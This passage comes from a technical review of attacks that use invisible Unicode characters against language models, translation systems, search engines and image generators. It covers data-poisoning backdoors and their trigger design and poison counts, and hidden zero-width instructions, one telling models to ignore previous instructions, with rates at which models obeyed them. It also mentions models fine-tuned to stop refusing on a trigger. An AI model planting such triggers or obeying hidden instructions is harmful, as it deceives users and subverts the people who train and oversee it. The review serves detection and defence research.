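3. For each candidate, it builds a rival out of three others, $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$, by the formula $p_a + F \times (p_b - p_c)$. The number $F$ controls the size of the step. The rival keeps some of the old candidate's numbers.
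4. If the rival scores at least as well, it replaces the old candidate.
5. The program repeats the last two steps up to ten times and keeps the best candidate.

With these settings, a search queries the model about 350 times per sentence. Each search took an average of 432 seconds against an English-French translation model, so one machine would need 60 hours to attack the 500 test sentences at a single budget.

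One example is the sentence "And I think about my father." BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with a human translation. In the table, a vertical bar marks each invisible character.

| Altered words | Rough meaning of the French output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | And I think about my father. | 100 |
| a\|bout | And I think it's the end of the road for my father. | 19.3 |
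| think\|, fat\|her | And I think the worry about my body fat worries her. | 12.4 |
| An\|d, thi\|nk, f\|ather | One person's "soul" must not be confused with another's. | 1.9 |
| five insertions | "And", repeated dozens of times | 0.9 |

The first two errors seem to come from the pieces of the split words. "Bout" is French for "end", and the model put it into the translation. The joiner split "father" into "fat" and "her", and both meanings appear in the output. Here the joiner causes errors by separating letters that belong together, not by carrying any meaning for the model.

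Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models: IBM's classifier of toxic comments, a BERT model that finds names in text, and a model that identifies emotions using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other techniques did work on them. Boucher and colleagues suggest either that the models had met invisible characters in training or that their tokenizers ignored them. For the two BERT models, the second explanation is almost certainly right, because BERT's usual cleaning step deletes all three zero-width characters named above.

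### What carries over to backdoors

Neither group tested poisoning, although both mention it. Pajola and Conti describe an attacker who puts a rare sequence of zero-width characters into a small part of the training data and later uses it as a trigger, but leave this attack outside the scope of their paper. Boucher and colleagues list invisible poisoning of training sets among the possible uses of their techniques, but all their experiments altered the input to a finished model. In the *BadNL* experiments, Chen and colleagues planted invisible characters in the training data.

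Evasion and poisoning attacks both depend on the difference between what the screen shows and what the tokenizer receives, so the evasion studies are good evidence that text can look normal to a person and still reach a model in altered form. Deleting invisible characters from the input stops both attacks, as does running optical character recognition on an image of the text, a defence that Boucher and colleagues tested against evasion. The attacks differ in most other respects.

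| | Evasion attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must be able to change | the input | the input, and earlier the training data or the model |
| When the attacker does the difficult work | for each new input, if the attack uses a search | once, before the model is in use |
| Where the character goes | where it does the most damage | where the poisoned examples taught the model to expect it |
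| What the attacker gets | usually an error | an output chosen in advance |
| Effect on other models | they may make similar mistakes | none, unless they have the same backdoor |
| After someone deletes the character | the model answers normally | the model answers normally but keeps the backdoor |

Evasion depends on position because only some words matter to the answer. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the search from *Bad Characters* to hide evidence from a fact-checking system. The search often changed the names and main verbs that linked the evidence to the claim. The model attacked was a BERT classifier, so look-alike letters probably had more effect than invisible characters. When Gao and colleagues used variation selectors to try to get past the safety training of four language models, random selectors succeeded on at most 28% of harmful requests and carefully chosen ones on at least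 80%.

A backdoor attacker can avoid this search because the poisoned examples teach the model what to do when the character appears. The character does not need to damage an important word, but the attacker must use it the same way in the examples and in the later input.

An evasion attacker can often steer a model to a particular output if the model has only a few possible outputs, although Pajola and Conti say this is impossible. Boucher and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They tried to force each of the three labels in turn and succeeded in up to 80% of attempts with five changes. A third of the attempts needed no attack, because the target was the correct label. If all of those succeeded, the attack produced the intended wrong label in about 70% of the other attempts. These figures are for the best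 of their four techniques, which may not be the one that uses invisible characters.

Making a model choose among three labels is still much easier than making it write a particular sentence. Training can link a character to a whole sentence, and the attacker can then add the same character to inputs written after training.

The evasion results are a poor guide to which models an attacker could backdoor. A model may be unaffected by invisible characters because its tokenizer deletes them, in which case it can't learn them as a trigger. But an attacker can still teach a model to respond to one of these characters if the model receives them and has only learned to ignore them. Amazon Comprehend's scores did not change in Pajola and Conti's tests, but nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation applies.

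A model that is easy to evade can still be a poor target for a backdoor. The word-based classifiers were the easiest to evade, but if the trigger reached them as the unknown token, rare names and misspellings would also activate the backdoor.

### Planted results in search engines

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, studied an attack that falls between evasion and poisoning. The attacker gets a chosen result without training any model.

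They describe a person who promotes an unproven drug by publishing several web pages that praise it, each with the same hidden change to the drug's name. Once a search engine has indexed the pages, the person advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. A reader who copies the name into the search box gets the planted pages, because only they contain that exact string, while a reader who types the name gets ordinary results.

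The researchers tested this on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, a free search program, using altered copies of a simplified English Wikipedia. They used three measures. "Disruption" is the share of the ordinary results that disappear when someone alters the query. "Hiding" succeeds if an altered page does not appear in the results for the ordinary query. "Surfacing" succeeds if the page appears for the altered query. Hiding and surfacing resemble the two scores for a backdoor, because the planted page must stay hidden normally and appear when the signal is present. High surfacing alone proves little, because a search engine that deletes invisible characters from both pages and queries could return the altered page for either query.

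Google partly behaved this way, since joiners and non-joiners failed to hide most of the pages containing them from ordinary queries. The researchers report successful attacks on all three search engines with at least some of the alterations, and on the search chatbots that Google and Microsoft offered at the time.

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, calls the altered query a "hidden trigger". It isn't a backdoor in the language-model sense, because the link between signal and response is in the search index, and the company can break that link by removing the planted pages. But an attacker who has backdoored a chatbot could use the same delivery method, publishing a phrase that contains the trigger and relying on other people to copy it into the chat window, since retyping it would leave out the trigger.

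### How often language models act on hidden text

Evasion studies measure mistakes, but a large language model can also decode an invisible message and follow it. Anyone who suspects a backdoor needs to know how often an untampered model does this. The best available measurement comes from Graves's *Reverse CAPTCHA*, the trivia experiment that used zero-width binary code or Unicode tags to hide instructions to give a different answer.

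The models answered 30 questions, with four levels of help:

1. No hint.
2. A note listing the invisible code points and saying that they encode an instruction.
3. Full rules for decoding them.
4. Full rules, with a hidden message that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Graves tested every model with and without a tool for running Python code. The table gives the share of responses, across all four levels of help, that contained the hidden word but not the correct one.

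| Model | No tool, both encodings | Tool, both encodings | Zero-width code, with and without tool | Tags, with and without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

These averages are too high a baseline for a document that just contains invisible characters, because three of the four levels included a hint. The no-hint rates mentioned earlier, at most 1.1% without the tool and 11% with it, are a better guide.

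Even the 1.1% is a rough figure. Graves usually collected 90 answers per condition, and one answer in 90 is 1.1%. By the method Graves uses for margins of error, one success in 90 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 6%.

GPT-5.2 almost never followed a message in tags, even when Graves explained the encoding. Graves suggests that the tokenizer may be responsible. A filter that removes tags before they reach the model would also explain the result, and the classroom study of hidden text in assignment briefs attributed GPT-5's failure to respond to tags to such a filter. If GPT-5.2 had one too, it never received the hidden instructions, so the 0.1% rate would not show that it resists them.

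At the fourth level of help, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 obeyed the forceful messages less often than the plain ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed them more often (59.6% against 43.7%). Every forceful message came with full decoding rules, while some plain ones came with no hint. This difference could explain Sonnet's increase, and it makes the drop in the other two models more convincing. Graves suggests that these two models learned in training to resist openly hostile instructions. A backdoor would not meet the same kind of resistance, because its trigger contains no instruction for the model to recognize.

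### Telling a backdoor from decoding or damage

Suppose that a model gives a suspicious answer to a document with invisible characters in it. How strongly this points to a backdoor depends on how often an untampered model would do the same:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{suspicious answer} \mid \text{backdoored model})}{P(\text{suspicious answer} \mid \text{untampered model})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the answer is no evidence either way. Take a backdoor that works 98% of the time, and a document whose invisible characters also spell out an instruction to give that answer. With Graves's highest rates for untampered models, the ratio would be:

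- about 89 with no hint and no tool (98 divided by 1.1)
- about 9 with a tool but no hint (98 divided by 11)
- about 1 with a tool and full decoding rules, for the models that obeyed most often.

If one model in 10,000 had such a backdoor, a single suspicious answer with a likelihood ratio of 89 would still leave the probability that the tested model has one under 1%. An investigator should therefore repeat the test on different inputs and run the same inputs through a model from a trusted source.

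Changing the hidden message is another useful test. If the invisible characters encode "Reply VIOLET" and the investigator changes "VIOLET" to "GREEN", a model that decodes the message should change its answer to match. A backdoored model will either give the same payload as before or, if the change has destroyed the trigger, answer normally.

Decoding can also leave traces. When models in Graves's experiments used the Python tool to obey a hidden message, they typically wrote code to convert the characters into letters. The absence of such code doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes decoded messages without the tool.

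With a classifier, the more likely mistake is to attribute errors to a backdoor when the characters would cause them without poisoning. Inserting one invisible character into each negative word raised the share of negative tweets that Pajola and Conti's unpoisoned, word-based classifier labelled positive from 6.3% to 37.3%. If an attacker poisoned a similar classifier to label tweets positive and reported a 98% attack success rate with the same characters in the same places, the classifier might have labelled more than a third of those tweets positive without the poisoning. A fair experiment would also add the trigger to a clean model's inputs and report how often the payload appears.

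Moving the character from inside a word to between two words can help separate the two effects, because there it splits neither word and should usually do less damage. If the classifier still gives the attacker's label almost every time, a backdoor becomes the better explanation. If the label returns to normal, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have learned to respond to the character only inside a word.

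## How a model learns to respond to an invisible character

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. If an invisible character appears in some of those examples and always comes with the same answer, linking the two is one of the easiest ways to reduce the errors. The person running the training doesn't have to do anything unusual for the model to learn this link.

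### The poisoned training objective

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write a backdoor attack as a sum that training tries to make as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation:

$$L = \sum_{(x,\,y)\, \in\, D} \ell\big(M(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\, \in\, P} \ell\big(M(x \oplus \tau),\, y_t\big)$$

*M* is the model, and *D* is the set of clean examples, each a text *x* with its correct label *y*. *P* is the set of texts the attacker poisons, $x \oplus \tau$ is a text with the trigger $\tau$ added, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen answer. The loss $\ell$ measures the error on one example. For a classifier, it is usually $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the training label.

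Suppose a training set has 10,000 film reviews, and an attacker has added a zero width space to 300 negative ones and labeled them "positive". A model that classifies reviews accurately but ignores the character might give a negative review a 5% chance of being positive. Each poisoned example then adds $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, and all 300 add about 900. If the 9,700 clean examples add 0.2 each, the total is about 2,840.

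A model that responds to the character can assign those 300 reviews a 99% probability of being positive, which cuts their loss from 900 to 3 and the total loss by almost a third. The loss on the clean examples doesn't rise, because none of them contains the character. The model could also memorize the 300 reviews one by one, but associating the character with the positive label works for all of them.

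*Which* feature a model picks up depends partly on how strongly the feature leans towards one label. *BITE* (2022), a paper on word triggers, measures this with a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0\,(1 - p_0)/f}}$$

Here *f* is the number of examples that contain the feature, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those that have the target label, and $p_0$ is the share of the whole dataset that has that label. A feature with no connection to the label scores near zero. The table gives invented examples for a dataset in which half the reviews are positive.

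| Feature | Reviews containing it | Share labelled positive | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" | 6,000 | 50.5% | 0.8 |
| The word "excellent" | 300 | 80% | 10.4 |
| Zero width space, only in poisoned reviews | 300 | 100% | 17.3 |
| Zero width space, also in 300 clean reviews | 600 | 75% | 12.2 |

Real words rarely correlate perfectly with a label, since even "excellent" appears in sarcastic reviews. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that triggers in poisoned datasets correlated with the target label far more strongly than ordinary features did.

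The last row of the table shows why a trigger should be rare. If 150 negative clean reviews also contain the character, a model that answers "positive" whenever the character appears will get those reviews wrong. Training then favours either a weaker response or a narrower rule, such as responding to the character only inside a word.

Chen and colleagues found that rarer verb tenses worked better as triggers. A very rare tense ("will have been losing") worked almost perfectly. The present perfect ("has lost") appears in 44% of the reviews in IMDB, a film-review dataset, and using it as the trigger there lowered both attack success and accuracy by about 10 points. In SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews, only 5.3% of the texts contain that tense, and attack success fell by just half a point.

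A model can learn a trigger even when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) trained a model to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, and added a quotation mark to 10% of the training examples where it does. The model then answered "follows" with high confidence whenever the mark was present, even when that answer was wrong. Correctly labelled examples usually teach the trigger less strongly than mislabelled ones, because the model can already predict the label from the words, so the trigger reduces the loss by less.

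### What changes inside the model

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads pass information between tokens. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* measured how much attention each token receives from the others in BERT classifiers. In backdoored classifiers, the most focused 1% of heads attended far more to the trigger than to other tokens, while clean models attended to the same tokens about equally.

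Khilar examined the weights and found that fine-tuning had changed the early layers by an unusually large amount for one of the trigger's tokens. These changes are a sign of the backdoor but don't fully account for it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

More detailed evidence comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French models. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. One trigger, a Latin phrase of nine tokens, makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads in the first 10 to 20% of the layers combine those tokens into a single signal at the end of the phrase. When a tokenizer splits a zero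 width space into three bytes, the model probably has to combine them in a similar way, since each byte also occurs in other characters.

The model seems to produce the payload with machinery it already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the ordinary choice of language. Three to six heads were on both lists, or 18% to 43% of all the heads listed. The model could already write French, so training only had to connect the trigger to that ability.

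### From an invisible character to a label

Chen and colleagues tested invisible characters on three datasets. They trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, from scratch for IMDB and a set of Amazon product reviews, and fine-tuned BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT, for SST-5. They inserted invisible characters into the first, middle or last word of each poisoned text. The table gives their main results for insertion into the last word.

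| Dataset | Labels | Model | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | LSTM | 99.9% | −0.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | LSTM | 99.3% | −0.1% |
| SST-5 | 5 | BERT-large | 100% | +1.5% |

On IMDB, they also varied the number of edits to the word, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy for each position of the altered word.

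| Altered word | Success, 1 edit | Success, 2 edits | Success, 3 edits | Accuracy, 1 edit | Accuracy, 2 edits | Accuracy, 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.5% | 90.8% | 100% | 82.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Middle | 71.8% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Last | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

The last word is clearly the best place for the trigger in the LSTM. With one edit, moving the trigger from the last word to the first lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, so the claim that the attack has a negligible effect on accuracy depends on the trigger's position. This is probably because an LSTM reads from left to right and keeps a running summary, which retains less of a trigger near the start of a long review. BERT can connect any two positions directly, and the attack on it had a 100% success rate at all three positions.

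The paper's abstract gives a different figure for SST-5, 98.9%, because that figure is for a poisoning rate of 3%, while the main SST-5 result is for a rate of 100%. Chen and colleagues define the rate unusually, as the share $r$ of clean texts that they copy, poison and add to the original dataset. The poisoned share of the final data is therefore $r/(1+r)$, which is 2.9% for the abstract's figure and 50% for the main result.

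The high rate made the trigger especially easy to learn. The training set contained every sentence twice, once as written with its true label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label. When the two labels differed, the model could choose between them only by using the trigger. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's training set would be unlikely to manage this. The 98.9% result, which is still very high, is therefore more relevant to such an attacker.

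Some of the paper's reporting is unclear. It says that the experiments before its test of poisoning rates used a rate of 100%, but the 99.9% for IMDB also appears in the table of edits, where the stated rate is 10%. The abstract also pairs 98.9% with a 1.5% gain in accuracy, the same gain that the paper reports for the main result.

Chen and colleagues then tried a harder payload. They fine-tuned an English-German translation model so that a trigger at the start of a sentence made it add "Ich liebe Deutsch" ("I love German") to an otherwise normal translation. Invisible characters produced the whole added sentence more than 90% of the time, and the BLEU score fell by less than 0.2. This required poisoning more than 0.6% of the training data, or over 27,000 of the 4.56 million sentence pairs.

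### Testing the unknown-token explanation

According to Chen and colleagues, an invisible character turns the whole word containing it into the unknown token, and the model learns to link that token to the target label. This explanation is plausible for the LSTMs if their vocabulary consisted of whole words.

However, the explanation doesn't fit the table of edits. If one invisible character already makes a word unknown, adding two more should change nothing, since the model receives the same token. Yet with the trigger in the middle word, success rose from 71.8% to 99.6%. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, or the table may include some visible misspellings, which the paper also studies. Changing one letter can produce another real word, as with "not" and "knot", but changing three rarely does.

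BERT poses a more serious problem because its usual cleaning step deletes control codes and zero-width characters before tokenization. The version that Chen and colleagues used, which keeps capital letters, also has this step. With it in place, a poisoned sentence and its clean original would have reached the model as the same tokens. The same input would then have been labeled, say, neutral in half the data and strongly positive in the other half. No model could have responded to the trigger every time and also kept its accuracy on clean sentences.

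The reported results are therefore possible only if something about the trigger got past the cleaning. Chen and colleagues must have switched the cleaning off, sent the words straight to the vocabulary lookup, or put the unknown token into the text themselves. Any of these would fit their explanation, because BERT's vocabulary lookup marks a whole word as unknown if it contains a character missing from the vocabulary. The paper mentions only "standard preprocessing techniques" for the LSTMs and doesn't describe a special setting for BERT.

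An attacker who only contributes data could not rely on this trigger, because using BERT in the ordinary way would delete it from every example. The 100% result shows that BERT can learn such a trigger, but not that the attack would work on a typical BERT system.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which BERT's cleaning step leaves in place because they are letters. The altered words again became unknown tokens, and the model linked them to the payload. But any unknown word in the right position then acts as the trigger. Look-alike letters also aren't strictly invisible, since some fonts draw them slightly differently.

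### From an invisible cue to an invisible reply

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* provides the best evidence about generative language models, although its hidden marks have a benign purpose: they let writers detect that a model was trained on their documents. Each mark has two invisible parts, a trigger followed by a payload. A model trained on marked documents learns to produce the payload when given the trigger.

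The method has five steps:

1. The writer receives a mark of eight groups, each made of four invisible characters. The first five groups are the cue, and the last three are the reply.
2. A program cuts each document into pieces and inserts one group about every eight words. Odd-numbered pieces carry the first four groups of the cue, over and over. Even-numbered pieces carry the fifth group followed by the reply.
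3. Someone fine-tunes a model on a collection that includes the marked documents.
4. The writer sends the model an odd-numbered piece and the beginning of the next piece, up to the point where the cue is complete. The model continues the text.
5. The program deletes all visible characters from the model's answer and checks whether the twelve characters of the reply appear in order.

The researchers grouped the characters because single ones had given weak results in early trials. They suggest that a model may treat a very short group as noise. In a very long group, the last characters are too far from the preceding visible word for the model to connect the two. The researchers chose groups of four by experiment.

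The main tests used two models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, fine-tuned on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. With only a few marked documents, the models almost never gave the reply. Above a threshold, the reply rate rose steeply, then levelled off between 75% and 98%. For blog posts, the threshold was about 40 marked documents for Llama and 60 for Mistral.

The mark appeared in training more often than these counts suggest. A typical blog post contained about 12 cycles of four groups. Half of the cycles had the opening of the cue and half had the reply. Training went through the collection three times, so with 40 marked posts, the reply appeared around 700 times.

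The length of the reply helps to explain the steep rise. Mistral's tokenizer needs four tokens for most invisible characters, so twelve characters take up to 48 tokens, and the model has to get every one right. If each token has the same chance *q* of being right, the chance of a complete reply is $q^{48}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a complete reply |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
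| 95% | 9% |
| 97.4% | 28% |
| 99% | 62% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model can therefore learn most of the mark before the test detects anything. With a little more training data, it then goes from giving almost no complete replies to giving them in a large majority of cases. A payload that needs only one correct token, such as a label, should appear more gradually.

### Missed marks and false replies

At 40 marked blog posts, Mistral gave the reply to 28% of prompts. That is low for a backdoor but plenty for the writer, who can send one prompt for each post. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 40 fail is:

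$$(1 - 0.28)^{40} = 0.72^{40} \approx 0.000002$$

This is about 2 in a million. At 30 posts the success rate was only 6%, and the same formula gives $0.94^{30}$, or about 16%. (The paper's text puts the chance of a miss at 30 documents below 1% for every model and dataset, but its own table agrees with the 16%.)

The assumption of independence is too generous because some marks are harder to learn than others. The researchers tested five marks with each of the two models on each of the three kinds of text, and found the mark in 29 of the 30 cases. In the other case, Mistral never completed the mark, which was used on news articles. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵ of a complete miss for that model and dataset. But the formula describes an average mark, and prompts that use the same badly learned mark all fail together.

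The researchers also tried 99 marks that were not in the training data. In more than 100,000 prompts, no model gave the reply that belonged to one of them. This is strong evidence that a detected mark came from training. It is less informative about backdoors, because a model has almost no chance of writing a particular twelve-character string it has never seen. The test did not measure whether a *wrong* cue brings out a reply the model did learn, which is the important question for a backdoor.

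The prompts also contained the documents' words, which had appeared with the mark in training and may have helped produce the reply. The words can't be the full explanation, because each marked document appeared equally often in training whether there were 10 or 100 of them, and the reply appeared reliably only with the larger numbers. But the experiment doesn't show how well the mark would work in a new text, where an attacker would want to use it.

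Including several marks in the data made the replies more reliable. Mistral's success rate was roughly 50–70% with one mark and above 85% with 50 marks, each in its own set of documents. This may be because every mark gives the model practice in writing rare bytes, so it only has to learn which characters belong together.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, showed the same trend. It did worse than the smaller models with few marks, but reached high rates on all three kinds of text as the number of marks grew. The researchers gave it 100 documents per mark because of its size. They didn't report how it did with 40 per mark, so the result doesn't establish that a bigger model needs more. With 50 marks, 5,000 documents carried a mark. If the collection had 5,000 documents, as in the matching tests of the smaller models, every document was marked, so the test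 doesn't represent an attacker who controls a small share of the data.

In all these experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. They don't claim that the method works for pretraining or for every kind of full fine-tuning.

### Choosing a label and writing a sequence

The label experiments and the reply experiments show two different abilities. The amount of information in the payload roughly measures the gap between them. Choosing one of five labels takes $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. Choosing twelve characters from an alphabet of 121 takes $12 \times \log_2 121$, or 83 bits.

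| | Classifiers | Cue and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chen and colleagues | The provenance study |
| Models | LSTM, BERT-large | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Trigger | a word altered with invisible characters | 20 invisible characters in five groups |
| What the model may actually respond to | the unknown token | the bytes of those characters |
| Payload | one of 2 or 5 labels | 12 characters in the right order |
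| Text used to test the trigger | new | from the training documents |
| Success rate | 99% or more at the best position | 75 to 98% with enough marked documents |

A 28% rate of complete replies is better evidence of learning than a 28% rate for one label out of five, because a classifier that ignores the trigger will still pick the target label some of the time, while a model that has not learned the reply will practically never produce it. The last row therefore doesn't mean that classifiers are better at learning invisible triggers.

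The two results also differ in how specific the trigger is. If the classifiers in Chen and colleagues' work were responding to the unknown token, they couldn't distinguish one invisible character from another, or from a rare name. The tokenizers of Llama 2 and Mistral keep the characters distinct, and those models had to output specific ones in a specific order. The Llama 2 and Mistral result is the clearest demonstration that a language model can learn individual invisible characters.

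A normal backdoor would combine an invisible trigger with a visible payload, such as a false answer. This should be easier to learn than writing an invisible reply, because the model can already write ordinary text. The nearest published example is the added German sentence in the translation experiment. That experiment used at least 4,562 poisoned sentence pairs, which suggests that learning a visible payload can still take many poisoned examples, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether fewer would work.

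### How much poisoned data it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, the measure researchers had long used. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The trigger was a visible phrase that made the model write gibberish.

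Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to implant the backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 was not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the backdoor.

The training objective may explain why adding clean documents does little to weaken the backdoor. Documents without the trigger don't train the model to unlearn its response to the trigger. The attack's success would then depend on how many times training corrects the model on a poisoned example. Souly and colleagues found some support for this when they varied how the poisoned examples were spread across batches. A model adjusts its weights after each batch, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared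 a batch. They suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of successive adjustments.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop refusing when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. The model also rarely responded to phrases that resembled the trigger. The provenance study did not test its model with a wrong cue in this way.

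The provenance study's results are consistent with the idea that the absolute number of marked documents matters. When the researchers kept that number fixed and added unmarked documents, the reply rate went up and down without a clear trend. On news articles, Mistral's rate was about 25% with 1,000 documents in total, 74% with 3,000 and 25% again with 9,000. Swings that large could have hidden a moderate effect of dilution.

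The table compares the amounts. The figure of 250 sentences for SST-5 assumes the dataset's standard training set of about 8,500.

| Source | Trigger | Payload | Amount that was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | invisible characters | one label | about 250 sentences |
| Chen and colleagues | invisible characters | an added German sentence | over 27,000 sentence pairs |
| The provenance study | groups of invisible characters | invisible reply | 40 to 60 documents, for blog posts |
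| Li and colleagues | look-alike letters or machine-written sentences | a chosen answer to a question | 27 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | visible phrase | gibberish | 250 documents |

These numbers span a factor of 1,000, so 250 is not a general rule. It holds across different sizes of model for one trigger and one payload. The examples also differ in length, how often they repeat the trigger, and how many times the model trains on them. Li and colleagues needed only 27 examples, but they were updating a model that could already answer questions.

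### Large language models and invisible triggers

No published experiment seems to have planted an invisible-character trigger during the pretraining of a large language model. Evidence on fine-tuning is also limited. The cue-and-reply study is the closest, but a user would not see its payload. In *Invisible Safety Threat*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to respond to messages in zero-width characters. Models of that size can therefore learn to use these characters, but the fine-tuned models decode messages of any content rather than respond to one fixed trigger.

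The "invisible tokens" in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) are four entries that the attacker adds to the tokenizer's vocabulary, not Unicode characters. A separate program counts ordinary, visible trigger words in the user's requests and inserts one of the four entries into the model's input. The user doesn't see it because the software never displays it. The attacker must control the software around the model, and a search of the user's text for hidden characters would find nothing.

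*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the text as its trigger, so there is no character to see or delete. The attack's success rate approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the standard settings of BackdoorLLM, a public collection of attacks, to test a way of removing backdoors. Its triggers are a made-up word, a string of random letters, the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and certain sentence structures. The Gaperon triggers are also visible, and they succeed up to 99% of the time according to *LLM Forensics* (2026).

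In pretraining, 250 documents may not be enough for an invisible trigger. Souly and colleagues could choose a phrase that hardly occurs in clean text, but a zero width space occurs in Thai and Khmer and on many English pages. If one web document in 10,000 contains it, a training set of 260 million documents would have 26,000 clean examples, and 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 1% of all those containing the character. Responding to it every time would raise the loss, because it would almost always come with normal text. The attacker would need a combination that is rare on the web, such as the four-character groups of the provenance study, and nobody has reported how many documents a model needs to learn one of those in pretraining.

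## Invisible triggers in image generators and text-recognition systems

Researchers have also backdoored an image generator so that a zero width space (U+200B) in the written description changes the image it produces. Others have trained a text-recognition system to insert invisible characters into its transcripts of scanned pages.

### BadT2I

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, a backdoor attack on the open image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. The trigger is U+200B at the start of the prompt.

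Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a U-Net, the network that produces the picture. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, and the U-Net learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the U-Net starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

Zhai and colleagues tried three kinds of payload:

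- **Patch:** a small fixed picture, 128 pixels square, appears in the upper left corner.
- **Object:** a cat replaces the dog in the prompt, or a bicycle replaces a motorbike.
- **Style:** the whole picture becomes a black-and-white photo, a watercolour or an oil painting.

The loss has one part for the payload and one for normal behaviour. In slightly simplified notation:

$$L = \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\tau) - e\big\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c) - \hat{\epsilon}(z'_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

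Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net being trained and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is a frozen copy of the clean U-Net. The noisy images at step *t* are $z_t$ and $z'_t$, and $c_\tau$ and *c* are encoded prompts with and without the trigger. The second part penalizes the U-Net for departing from the clean model on clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues weighted the two parts equally ($\lambda = 0.5$).

In the first part, the target *e* depends on the payload. For a patch, it is the noise added to a picture that already contains the patch. For a style, it is the frozen model's prediction for the same prompt with words such as "black and white photo" added, so the attacker needs no pictures in that style. For an object, the attacker takes a picture of a cat, for example, changes "cat" to "dog" in the caption and adds the trigger. The U-Net then learns to predict what the frozen model predicts from the original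 caption. The object attack used only 250 captioned pictures of each object.

Despite the paper's title, an attacker who only contributes data could not use this loss, because it requires control of training. Zhai and colleagues also tried ordinary poisoning without the second part, at several poisoning rates. That method reproduced the patch less accurately and reduced image quality more.

The table gives the main results. It reports FID (Fréchet Inception distance) instead of clean accuracy. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The clean model scored 12.97.

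| Payload | Training steps | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 2,000 | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: smiling face | 2,000 | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 2,000 | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog to cat | 8,000 | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black-and-white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour | 8,000 | 60.1% | 13.25 |
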